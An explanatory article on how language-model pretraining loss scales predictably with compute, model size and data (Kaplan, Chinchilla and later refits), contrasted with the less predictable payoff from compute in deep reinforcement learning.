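# Predictable scaling of language-model pretraining and the uneven payoff from compute in reinforcement learning

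## Two kinds of training and what it means to forecast their payoff

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. So are game-playing agents such as OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The two differ in how their parameters get their values. A language model gets most of them from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. OpenAI Five got them from deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), which is trial and error in pursuit of reward. Around 2020 researchers found that the results of pretraining improve along a smooth curve as developers use more computation. A common account of the following years holds that this regularity drew money and computers towards language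 models, because nobody could draw such a curve for deep RL. The account is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### Learning from text

Pretraining starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the correct next token, and every token yields a correction.

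The measure of success is the loss, or cross-entropy. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in text that the network has not seen, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is measured in nats: −ln *p* is 0.11 nats when *p* is 0.9 and 1.39 nats when *p* is 0.25. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among *e*³ ≈ 20 equally likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which blind guessing would give a loss of 10.8. The loss can never reach zero, because no person or machine could predict the next word of every sentence.

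### Learning from reward

Deep RL trains a neural network on rewards for its actions instead of giving it text to copy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on the subject, defines the usual terms. An agent observes an environment, such as a game, and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that the neural network implements. The environment then changes and gives the agent a reward, which is a number. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the episode return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

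The corrections in RL can be sparse. In the simplest version of the method, as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, the agent may take thousands of actions before it gets a single score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function, which estimates partway through how well the agent is doing, can shorten the wait. The data also change during training, because the agent learns from experience generated by its own current policy, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the network does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives this feedback between policy and data as one reason to expect that deep RL might obey different laws from pretraining, if it obeys any.

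Their other reason is that a game's rewards are made up by its designer, whereas cross-entropy has a fixed meaning in information theory. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) use the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The return can therefore rise sharply while skill improves only gradually, so there is no reason to expect a smooth curve.

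Both kinds of training involve chance. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and, in deep RL, which actions the agent tries. Rerunning the same program with only the seed changed shows how much the result depends on chance. An agent that happens to find a good tactic early will collect different experience from then on, so a small early difference between runs can grow.

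### Counting compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

For a language model the count is easy. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

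C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1.4 PF-days.

In deep RL the equivalent is the number of operations per observation times the number of observations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculates this for DQN, an early agent that learned Atari games. Its network needed about 2.5 million multiply-adds per input, and training made 5 million updates on 32 inputs each. Multiplying by the same factor of 6, for the two operations in each multiply-add and the corrections, gives a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 0.00003 PF-days. When a developer hasn't published enough detail for this count, analysts multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and a guess at their utilization, often about a third. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within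 a factor of two or three.

These figures leave out some of the compute. Hilton and colleagues, for instance, count the network's operations but not the compute used to run the game. The figure for one run also excludes the repeats that a careful experimenter would want. If a result needs ten seeds to be trustworthy, the total compute is ten times larger.

### Reading a power law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, model size or data. The formula is usually a power law, L = a·C^b, where L is the loss, C the compute, b the exponent and a the coefficient. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

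log L = log a + b·log C,

which is a straight line with slope b. That is why these charts have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it.

If b is −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 4.00 falls to 3.57 after the first tenfold increase and to 3.18 after the second. Each of these steps takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less, even though the line on the chart looks like steady progress. If an analyst overestimates the compute of every run by a factor of two, the line shifts sideways but its slope stays the same.

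A pure power law cannot hold forever, because the loss would eventually fall below the minimum set by the uncertainty of language. Many fits therefore add a floor. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form L(C) = aC^b + c, in which c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The floor makes the line on the chart gradually flatten. This bend may be invisible over a short range, so a good fit to the existing points is weak evidence about runs with far more compute. An extrapolation test is a stronger check, in which researchers fit the curve to small runs and then compare it with a larger run that they left out of the fit. They have to keep the algorithm, the kind of data and the rules for choosing settings fixed throughout, or the curve will mix the effect of compute with the effect of other improvements.

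### The argument in four premises

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave probably the clearest explanation of why forecasting the payoff from training matters to a budget. They argued that scaling laws "de-risk" large models because a lab can invest a known sum and expect a roughly known result, whereas speculative research takes an open-ended sum and may produce nothing. Sutskever made the same point to Patel, saying that companies love pretraining because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources."

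Both were contrasting pretraining with research in general. Neither passage names deep RL as the loser. To get there one needs a further claim, and Zheng and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, supply it when they write that RL "has yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling", in a paper that goes on to propose laws of its own. Spelled out, the whole argument runs:

1. A lab can forecast the loss of a large pretraining run from small runs.
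2. Lower loss is worth paying for.
3. Labs could not forecast the payoff from compute in deep RL, meaning the improvement that a given increase in compute would buy.
4. Labs allocated their compute as they did because of this difference.

The first premise is the easiest to test. The second needs separate support, since customers don't pay for lower loss itself. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a developer can calculate what a model will earn if some economically valuable output scales smoothly with the loss. That condition may not hold. An accurate forecast can also be discouraging, if it shows that the next useful improvement would cost more than it would earn.

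The premise about deep RL is about what people could do at the time. A law fitted in 2026 does not show that a lab had one in 2020, though it might show that the obstacle was a poor choice of score or too few experiments rather than the nature of trial-and-error learning. The last premise is about motives, and it could be false even if the other three are true. Labs may have favoured language models because they could sell them, or because the demonstrations were impressive. Ganguli and colleagues list scientific and prestige motives alongside the economic one.

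### Three things "predictable" can mean

Much of the disagreement about the first and third premises comes from using one word for different properties.

A training method can be predictable in the sense that repeated runs give the same result. Researchers test this by running the same experiment several times at one scale with different random seeds, which involves no forecast.

It can also be predictable in the sense that a curve fitted on small runs still holds at larger scale. The investment argument depends on this kind of predictability. Repeatability doesn't guarantee it, because ten runs could agree perfectly at every small scale and the curve could still flatten at slightly larger ones. Conversely, individual runs may scatter widely while their average follows a clean line. A lab can then forecast the average but still get an unlucky result from the one large run it can afford.

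People sometimes also call scaling predictable when one curve serves many tasks. Pretraining loss is averaged over a wide variety of text, so a single curve describes the average improvement across all of it. In reinforcement learning, a curve for one game may extrapolate well but give no guidance about the next game, whose points measure something else. A lab would then have to pay for a new set of small runs for each game.

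Variation between seeds therefore doesn't prove that deep RL results were impossible to extrapolate. Even if an extrapolation succeeded in one game, the payoff from investing in RL more generally may still have been unpredictable.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to make the contrast sharp. A manager has money for one run of 100 PF-days. Before starting it, she does four small test runs of a language model and four of an agent in a game with a maximum score of 40 points. The largest test run of each kind uses 1 PF-day, so the big run would be 100 times larger.

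| Compute (PF-days) | Language model: loss | Game agent: mean episode return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.40 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | 9 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 10 |
| 100 (forecast) | 2.78 to 2.90 | 10, 17 or 70 |

The losses lie almost exactly on a power law with exponent −0.05, which gives a forecast of 2.78 for the big run. The 95% prediction interval is 2.73 to 2.84, but it assumes that the same power law holds at that scale. If she adds a floor of 1.5 nats, the curve fits all four points to within 0.03, and the forecast becomes 2.90. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varies by roughly 0.02 between seeds, so four runs can hardly settle which formula is right. The choice makes little difference to her, because both forecasts are far below the loss of 3.50 she already has.

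Her forecast for the game depends on which curve she assumes. If the agent has hit a plateau, the big run will score 10 again. A straight line through the returns against the logarithm of compute predicts 17, and a power law predicts 70, which is impossible under the rules of the game. When she repeats the 0.1 PF-day run with a new seed, the agent scores 3 instead of 9, and using that result in place of the first lowers the power-law forecast from 70 to 36. When she repeats the matching language-model run, the loss is 3.92 instead of 3.94, and her forecast changes by less than 0.01.

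For the language model, she knows the cost of training and can predict the loss to within about a tenth of a nat, but she doesn't know what a model with a loss of 2.8 will be able to do or whether anyone will pay for it. She also knows the cost of training the game agent. She knows exactly what a score of 35 would mean, because she wants an agent that plays the game well, but she can't say whether the agent would reach it. Training with more seeds and at more intermediate sizes might settle that, but would cost more money. If a strong player were valuable enough, she might reasonably take the risk without those extra runs. The forecast determines whether she should train the agent only if she can't afford to lose the money, or has to justify the spending in advance to someone who can't.

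## How language-model loss falls with model size, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the exponent of −0.05 used in the manager's forecast and published it in January 2020, along with similar laws for model size and data. These laws are the main evidence for the investment argument's first premise, that a lab can forecast the loss of a large pretraining run from small ones.

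### Error and data before 2020

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found the same kind of regularity two years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks to translate German, predict text, classify images and transcribe speech. For each task they took subsets of the training data, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for a good network at every size. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. On every task the error fell as a power of the number of training examples.

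The exponents ranged from about −0.07 for predicting words to −0.35 for classifying images, and nobody could derive them. Most theory gave −0.5 or −1. For example, the typical error in estimating a weighted coin's bias from m tosses shrinks as m^(−0.5), so a hundred times more tosses reduce the error to a tenth. A hundred times more text reduced the word-prediction models' loss by only about 26%.

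Better network designs moved the curve down without making it steeper, and two quite different designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. The choice of error measure did change the slope. For the same image classifiers, the share of pictures misidentified on the first guess fell with an exponent of −0.31, while the share misidentified on all five guesses fell with an exponent of −0.49.

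Hestness and colleagues already saw that predictable scaling could guide investment. They wrote that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany" and that enlarging the data and computation was a "lower-risk complement". Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than guessing, so tests that small would have shown no trend. The largest word-prediction models had a higher loss than the power law predicted, but retuning their training settings closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes well-tuned runs above a certain size.

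*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) predicts error from data and model size together, using a formula much like Kaplan and colleagues'.

### The experiments of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens in a window, here 1,024 tokens long, to predict the next one. The training text, WebText2, came from web pages linked on Reddit. Each link had earned at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody found it useful. The dataset had about 23 billion tokens, of which the team held back 660 million for testing.

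The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. Nearly all the models fell on a single curve with these tables excluded, but including them put models with different numbers of layers on different curves.

The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This makes forecasting easier, because small test models don't need exactly the same proportions as the large one.

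The same trend also held on other kinds of text. When models trained only on WebText2 were tested on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web, the loss on each fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, with a nearly constant gap between them.

### The three laws

The results fit three formulas:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C_min) = (C_c / C_min)^0.050

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of non-embedding parameters, D the number of training tokens and C_min the compute in PF-days. The exponents are positive here because N, D and C_min are in the denominators. The constants are N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ PF-days. Each is the value at which its formula would give a loss of 1. The constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how the developer splits text into tokens.

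C_min is the calculated amount of compute each result would have needed with much smaller batches. A training program processes tokens in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. Beyond a certain batch size, training with bigger batches takes fewer steps but wastes compute. The team trained most models with batches of about half a million tokens and used C_min to correct for this waste. The uncorrected compute gave an exponent of 0.057.

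| What grows | Loss after a tenfold increase | Loss after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 0.84 | × 0.59 |
| Training tokens | × 0.80 | × 0.52 |
| Compute | × 0.89 | × 0.71 |

Each law holds only when nothing else is holding the model back. The law for parameters assumes ample data and long training, the law for tokens assumes a large enough model, and the law for compute assumes ample data and the best model size for each budget. A fourth formula covers the case in which both size and data are limited:

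L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. In this fit they are 0.076 and 0.103, and the constants differ slightly from those above. By the formula, enlarging a model lowers the loss less when data is limited. With 1 billion tokens, going from 10 million to 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss from 3.34 to 2.96 to 2.79. With unlimited data, the same models would reach 3.29, 2.76 and 2.32.

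The compute law covers eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also derived its exponent from separate fits for model size, training steps and batch size, and got about 0.054, compared with the 0.050 they measured directly. Single-layer networks, which they excluded from the fit, made a visible bump in the compute curve. Their combined formula also fitted poorly with only about 20 million tokens of data.

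### Planning with a small exponent

With an exponent of 0.050, loss falls very slowly as compute grows. The law gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 PF-day, 2.37 at 10 and 1.88 at 1,000. Lowering the loss by 10% takes about 8 times as much compute, and halving it takes 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million.

Doubling the compute at 1 PF-day still lowers the loss by about 0.09 nats, more than four times the typical difference of 0.02 between random seeds. A few small runs can therefore show the trend clearly.

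When the exponent is small, a mistake in estimating it also has little effect on the predicted loss. Suppose the true value is 0.057 and a planner uses 0.050. She expects a thousandfold increase in compute to lower the loss from 2.66 to 1.88, but it actually lowers it to 1.79, so her forecast is off by about 5%. Scaling laws of this kind are better at predicting the loss from a given amount of compute than at estimating the compute needed to reach a given loss. With the same mistake, she would estimate that reaching 1.88 takes 1,000 times the compute, when it would actually take about 430 times.

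Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss within a single training run follows a predictable path after an initial period, so the early part of the run roughly indicates the final loss. A team can therefore notice a problem before it has used all the planned compute.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the January experiments. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues report a fit to the GPT-3 models' losses in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). Its compute exponent is 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050. At 1,000 PF-days, the new formula gives a loss of 1.84, compared with 1.88 from the old one.

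This isn't a strict test of extrapolation, because the 0.048 comes from a new fit that includes the larger models, which were trained on slightly different text with a context window twice as long. But if the curve had flattened sharply soon after 1.5 billion parameters, the new exponent should have been noticeably smaller. Henighan and colleagues write that scaling laws were part of the motivation for GPT-3.

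In their own experiments, they tested whether the pattern was specific to language by training transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, an image with its caption, or the answer to a computer-generated mathematics problem. The loss fell smoothly in every case, with only small changes to the training settings. For most of these data the curve bent visibly, so they fitted a power law plus a floor. They called the part above the floor the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

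The floor was easiest to see for images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. It was about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The reducible loss followed a power law almost down to the floor, with a compute exponent of 0.19. The exponent was 0.10 for 32 × 32 images, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. These exponents describe only the reducible loss, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.048 for language, which describes the whole loss.

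There were exceptions here too. On two types of probability problem, larger models gave more correct answers but had higher loss than some smaller ones, and the researchers excluded these problems from the main trend. The smallest image models did worse than the trend, and a few runs diverged late in training.

Even the GPT-3 results did not show where the loss floor is for language, and the fitted exponents depend on it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the results of six open Pythia models and found that leaving out the floor changed the model-size exponent by nearly a factor of two. They expect the same problem in the published exponents for GPT-3.

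They also fitted a curve to language models that Google DeepMind trained for its 2022 Chinchilla study, with a floor of 1.82 nats and a compute exponent of 0.178 for the reducible loss. The slope of the total loss, L, on a logarithmic chart is then 0.178 × (L − 1.82)/L. This slope is 0.053 at a loss of 2.6, close to OpenAI's January 2020 figure of 0.050, but only 0.031 at a loss of 2.2. OpenAI's figure is therefore best read as the average slope over the range it tested.

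### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noted that their equations cannot all hold at very large scale. They had calculated that the most efficient use of extra compute was mainly to train larger models, with the number of tokens growing only as C^0.26, or 1.8 times the data for ten times the compute. By the data law, the loss can then fall only as about C^(−0.03). The compute law predicts a faster fall, as C^(−0.050), so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

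At 10 million PF-days, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.19, but the data law predicts 1.33 for the number of tokens the model would have seen, so at least one of the laws must fail before that point. The researchers estimated that the two laws cross at about 10,000 PF-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The rounded constants in their paper put the crossing nearer 100,000 PF-days, because small changes in the exponents move it a lot. They speculated that the loss at the crossing, about 1.7 nats per token, might be close to the lowest achievable for language.

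Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in their image models. They suggested that small models use each token inefficiently and that larger ones gradually approach the limit set by the data. The compute curve would be steep until they reach that limit, then bend to follow the data curve. The Chinchilla study later showed that the advice to add so little data was wrong, so the exact crossing point no longer matters much.

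### Why the curve is smooth

Part of the explanation is that the loss is averaged over many tokens. The test set in the January experiments had 660 million tokens. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats and are roughly independent, their average is accurate to about 0.0001 nats. The loss also reflects small improvements in the model's predictions. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 2%, its loss on that word falls by 0.69 nats, even though it would still almost always guess wrong.

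Averaging over many skills may also help explain the power law. Suppose predicting text takes many separate skills, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city, and the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^−(1+a). Once a network has learned the n most common skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−a). The total loss therefore falls along a power law even if the network learns each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues proposed this idea in 2023, according to Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026).

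Averaging over examples can't fully explain the smooth trend, because single examples behave in much the same way. Henighan and colleagues picked a thousand images at random and plotted the loss on each one against model size. Nearly all the curves were smooth, and a quick check on passages of text gave the same result. However, the loss on each image still averages over 3,072 separate predictions.

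Loss is also easier to predict because developers fix the training text in advance. They train small and large models on text from the same source and evaluate them on the same test. A lucky guess early in training doesn't change the text a model sees later, whereas in deep RL it can change the data that follows.

All of this makes a smooth curve likely, but it does not explain why the curve should be a power law rather than one of the many other smooth shapes, or what sets the exponent's value.

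### Attempts to derive the exponents

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and they warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. By 2026 there were partial theories.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. They found that its strength at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^(−β). The second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to n^(−γ).

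The argument then takes three steps:

1. In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than this noise.
2. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the greatest useful distance, n* = P^(1/(2β)). More data let the model look further back.
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, the loss it could still remove is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which equals P^(−γ/(2β)).

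The exponent for data should therefore be γ/(2β). For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should then let a model use text from 3.7 times further back and cut the avoidable loss by about a third. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the formula gives 0.141. The team trained transformers on each collection, and the slopes matched both predicted exponents within the margins of error.

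Of these studies, this one came closest to calculating an exponent in advance, though not quite from text alone. There are too many possible passages to count, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Different kinds of model gave consistent values. The theory applies only when data are the bottleneck, and the useful distance in the experiments was a few tens of tokens. Nobody has tested the theory on trillions of tokens, and it does not give the exponent for compute.

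Enoch and Dohmatob studied limited model size instead. The frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to i^(−α), a pattern known as Zipf's law, with α about 0.94 in the two text collections they used. They gave a simple model too little capacity to store separate predictions for every word and calculated exactly how much accuracy it lost. Under some conditions the result has the same form as the empirical scaling laws, and no amount of extra data removes the error caused by limited capacity. But their model predicts each word from the previous word alone and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, so it is much simpler than a transformer that reads a thousand tokens.

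Both theories trace the slope to power laws in language. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a scaling law can arise without them. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections, generated sequences by moving randomly along the connections, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one, with an average exponent of about 0.75 for data. The power law fitted far better than an exponential curve. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 for artificial text based only on which word follows which, and about 0.50 for real text in the same set-up.

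The results are compatible if the statistics of language set the slope of the curve and something more general about training determines its shape. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm is part of the explanation. Small models often have enough parameters to represent a better solution than training finds, so the power law in model size might disappear if each size were trained with an ideal algorithm. The researchers also found that their fitted exponents changed with the range of runs they included. A lab that wants to forecast a large run therefore still has to measure the curve for its own training recipe.

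## Predicting a large pretraining run from small ones

A forecaster has to commit to a number before seeing the large run's result, whereas someone fitting a curve to finished runs can try several formulas, leave out a run that went wrong and choose the range over which the points look straight. The forecaster also has to decide how to set up a run that she can probably afford only once. Zheng and colleagues divide the task into three predictions: the loss, the best split of compute between model size and data, and the best training settings. A lab can get one right and another wrong. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 loss curve held up fairly well, for example, but several labs followed their mistaken advice on the split.

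### From test runs to a forecast

Labs differ in the details, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Fix the recipe, including the type of network, the mix of text and the training algorithm.
2. At small budgets, search for the best batch size and learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters), and fit how the best values change with compute.
3. Choose a series of budgets, perhaps from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of several sizes at each. Because C ≈ 6ND, a larger model gets fewer tokens for the same compute.
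4. Find the size with the lowest loss at each budget and fit a power law through these sizes. Extending the line gives the size of the large model, and dividing C by 6N gives its number of tokens.
5. Fit a second curve, usually a power law plus a floor, through the lowest losses and extend it to the large budget.
6. Write the forecast down, do the large run and compare.

### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

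Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, a lab with 100 times the compute should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters. Later models were larger but trained on no more text. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

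Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind remeasured the best split of compute between model size and training data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" began by training models of each size for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, C, it identified the run with the lowest loss. The model size used in that run grew as C^0.50.

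For the second estimate, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. On a chart of loss against size, the runs at one budget form a valley. Models left of the lowest point are too small to benefit fully from the training text, and models to the right are trained on too little of it. The lowest points of the nine valleys gave an exponent of 0.49.

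The third estimate came from a formula that they fitted to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Under a fixed budget, the best split is the point at which a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from seeing fewer tokens. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) then gives

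N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5. The fitted values gave 0.46.

All three estimates are far from 0.73. If the exponent is 0.5, a lab with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens.

To test this, the team chose the same compute budget as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. From their curves, they estimated that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It also needs much less compute to run, because it is a quarter of the size.

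Zheng and colleagues write that neither the 2020 study nor this one validated its predictions at larger scale. That criticism is fair about the loss but seems too harsh about the split, which Chinchilla did test. Still, that single comparison shows only that 70 billion parameters were better than 280 billion, not whether 40 or 100 billion would have been better still. Chinchilla also used a slightly different mix of text and a different version of the training algorithm, which may account for some of its lead.

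### A corrected formula and the cost of a bad split

The third estimate contained a mistake. Its exponent for model size was 0.46, only slightly below 0.50, but at Gopher's budget this led to a model of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered part of the data from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got α ≈ 0.35, β ≈ 0.37 (originally 0.28) and a floor of 1.82 nats (originally 1.69). The exponent for model size became 0.51, in line with the other two methods. They also showed that the original uncertainty ranges were far too narrow. Ranges that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

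The difference between the original estimate and the corrected formula matters more as compute budgets grow. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, extending the original estimate gives a model with about 430 billion parameters trained on 39 trillion tokens, while the corrected formula gives one with about a trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens.

The corrected formula also lets us estimate how much was lost by following the 2020 advice. Suppose a lab has trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and now has 100 times the compute.

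| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 100 times the compute, 2020 advice | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.15 |
| 100 times the compute, equal scaling | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |

The two large models differ by only about 0.02 nats, roughly the difference between two random seeds. Loss changes little near the optimal model size, so a lab could follow the wrong advice and still get nearly the loss it expected. But loss falls so slowly with compute that even a 0.02-nat improvement takes a lot more of it. With equal scaling, the lab could have matched the 29-billion-parameter model with about a third less compute, and would have had a much smaller model to run. The wasted share grows with scale, and the same formula gives about half the compute for Gopher.

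The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a split of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, spending more on training so that each answer costs less.

### Why the small runs misled

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Training programs usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through. A model measured at that point has a higher loss than one whose schedule was meant to end there. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar explanation, that the 2020 Kaplan study relied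 on the early part of training runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the suspected causes one at a time. The learning-rate schedule turned out not to be essential. Three other things explained the gap:

- Kaplan and colleagues left the network's final layer, which turns its output into probabilities for each token, out of their compute count. In a small model this layer does much of the work.
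- They raised the learning rate from zero over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.5 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so it would have finished before this warmup was over.
- They did not retune the training settings for each size of model.

With these corrected, the exponent agreed with Chinchilla's.

Pearce and Song reached a similar answer by calculation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the exponent a researcher would find if she used only small models and left out the embedding tables, as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got a value close to 0.73.

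With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 4 layers of width 128 has about 0.8 million parameters outside its embedding table and 6.4 million inside it. A network with 12 layers of width 768 has 85 million outside and 39 million inside. From the first network to the second, the count without embeddings grows 108-fold, but the full count grows only 17-fold. Among small models, leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best size seem to grow much faster than it does.

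The two papers partly describe the same problem, because the final layer is as large as the embedding table. The distortion shrinks as models grow. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of those in the Chinchilla study had more than 500 million. A straight line fitted to the small models therefore extended the distortion to sizes at which it no longer existed. This problem could go unnoticed even if the points lay very close to the line.

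Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in the Chinchilla fit at their largest compute budgets, which suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be smaller than a straight line implies.

### Forecasts of the loss itself

The best-known forecast of a large run's loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company fitted its power law plus a floor to models that had the same training method but used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A hundred such models would add no more than 1% to the cost of the large run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the large run started, without using any results from it, and GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve. (It made a similar forecast for a test of programming ability.)

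This test extrapolates over four orders of magnitude, far more than the factor of 200 between the Chinchilla study's nine budgets and Chinchilla itself. But outsiders can't repeat it, because the report doesn't give the model size, training data or absolute compute. It shows the result as a point on a chart and doesn't give the size of the error.

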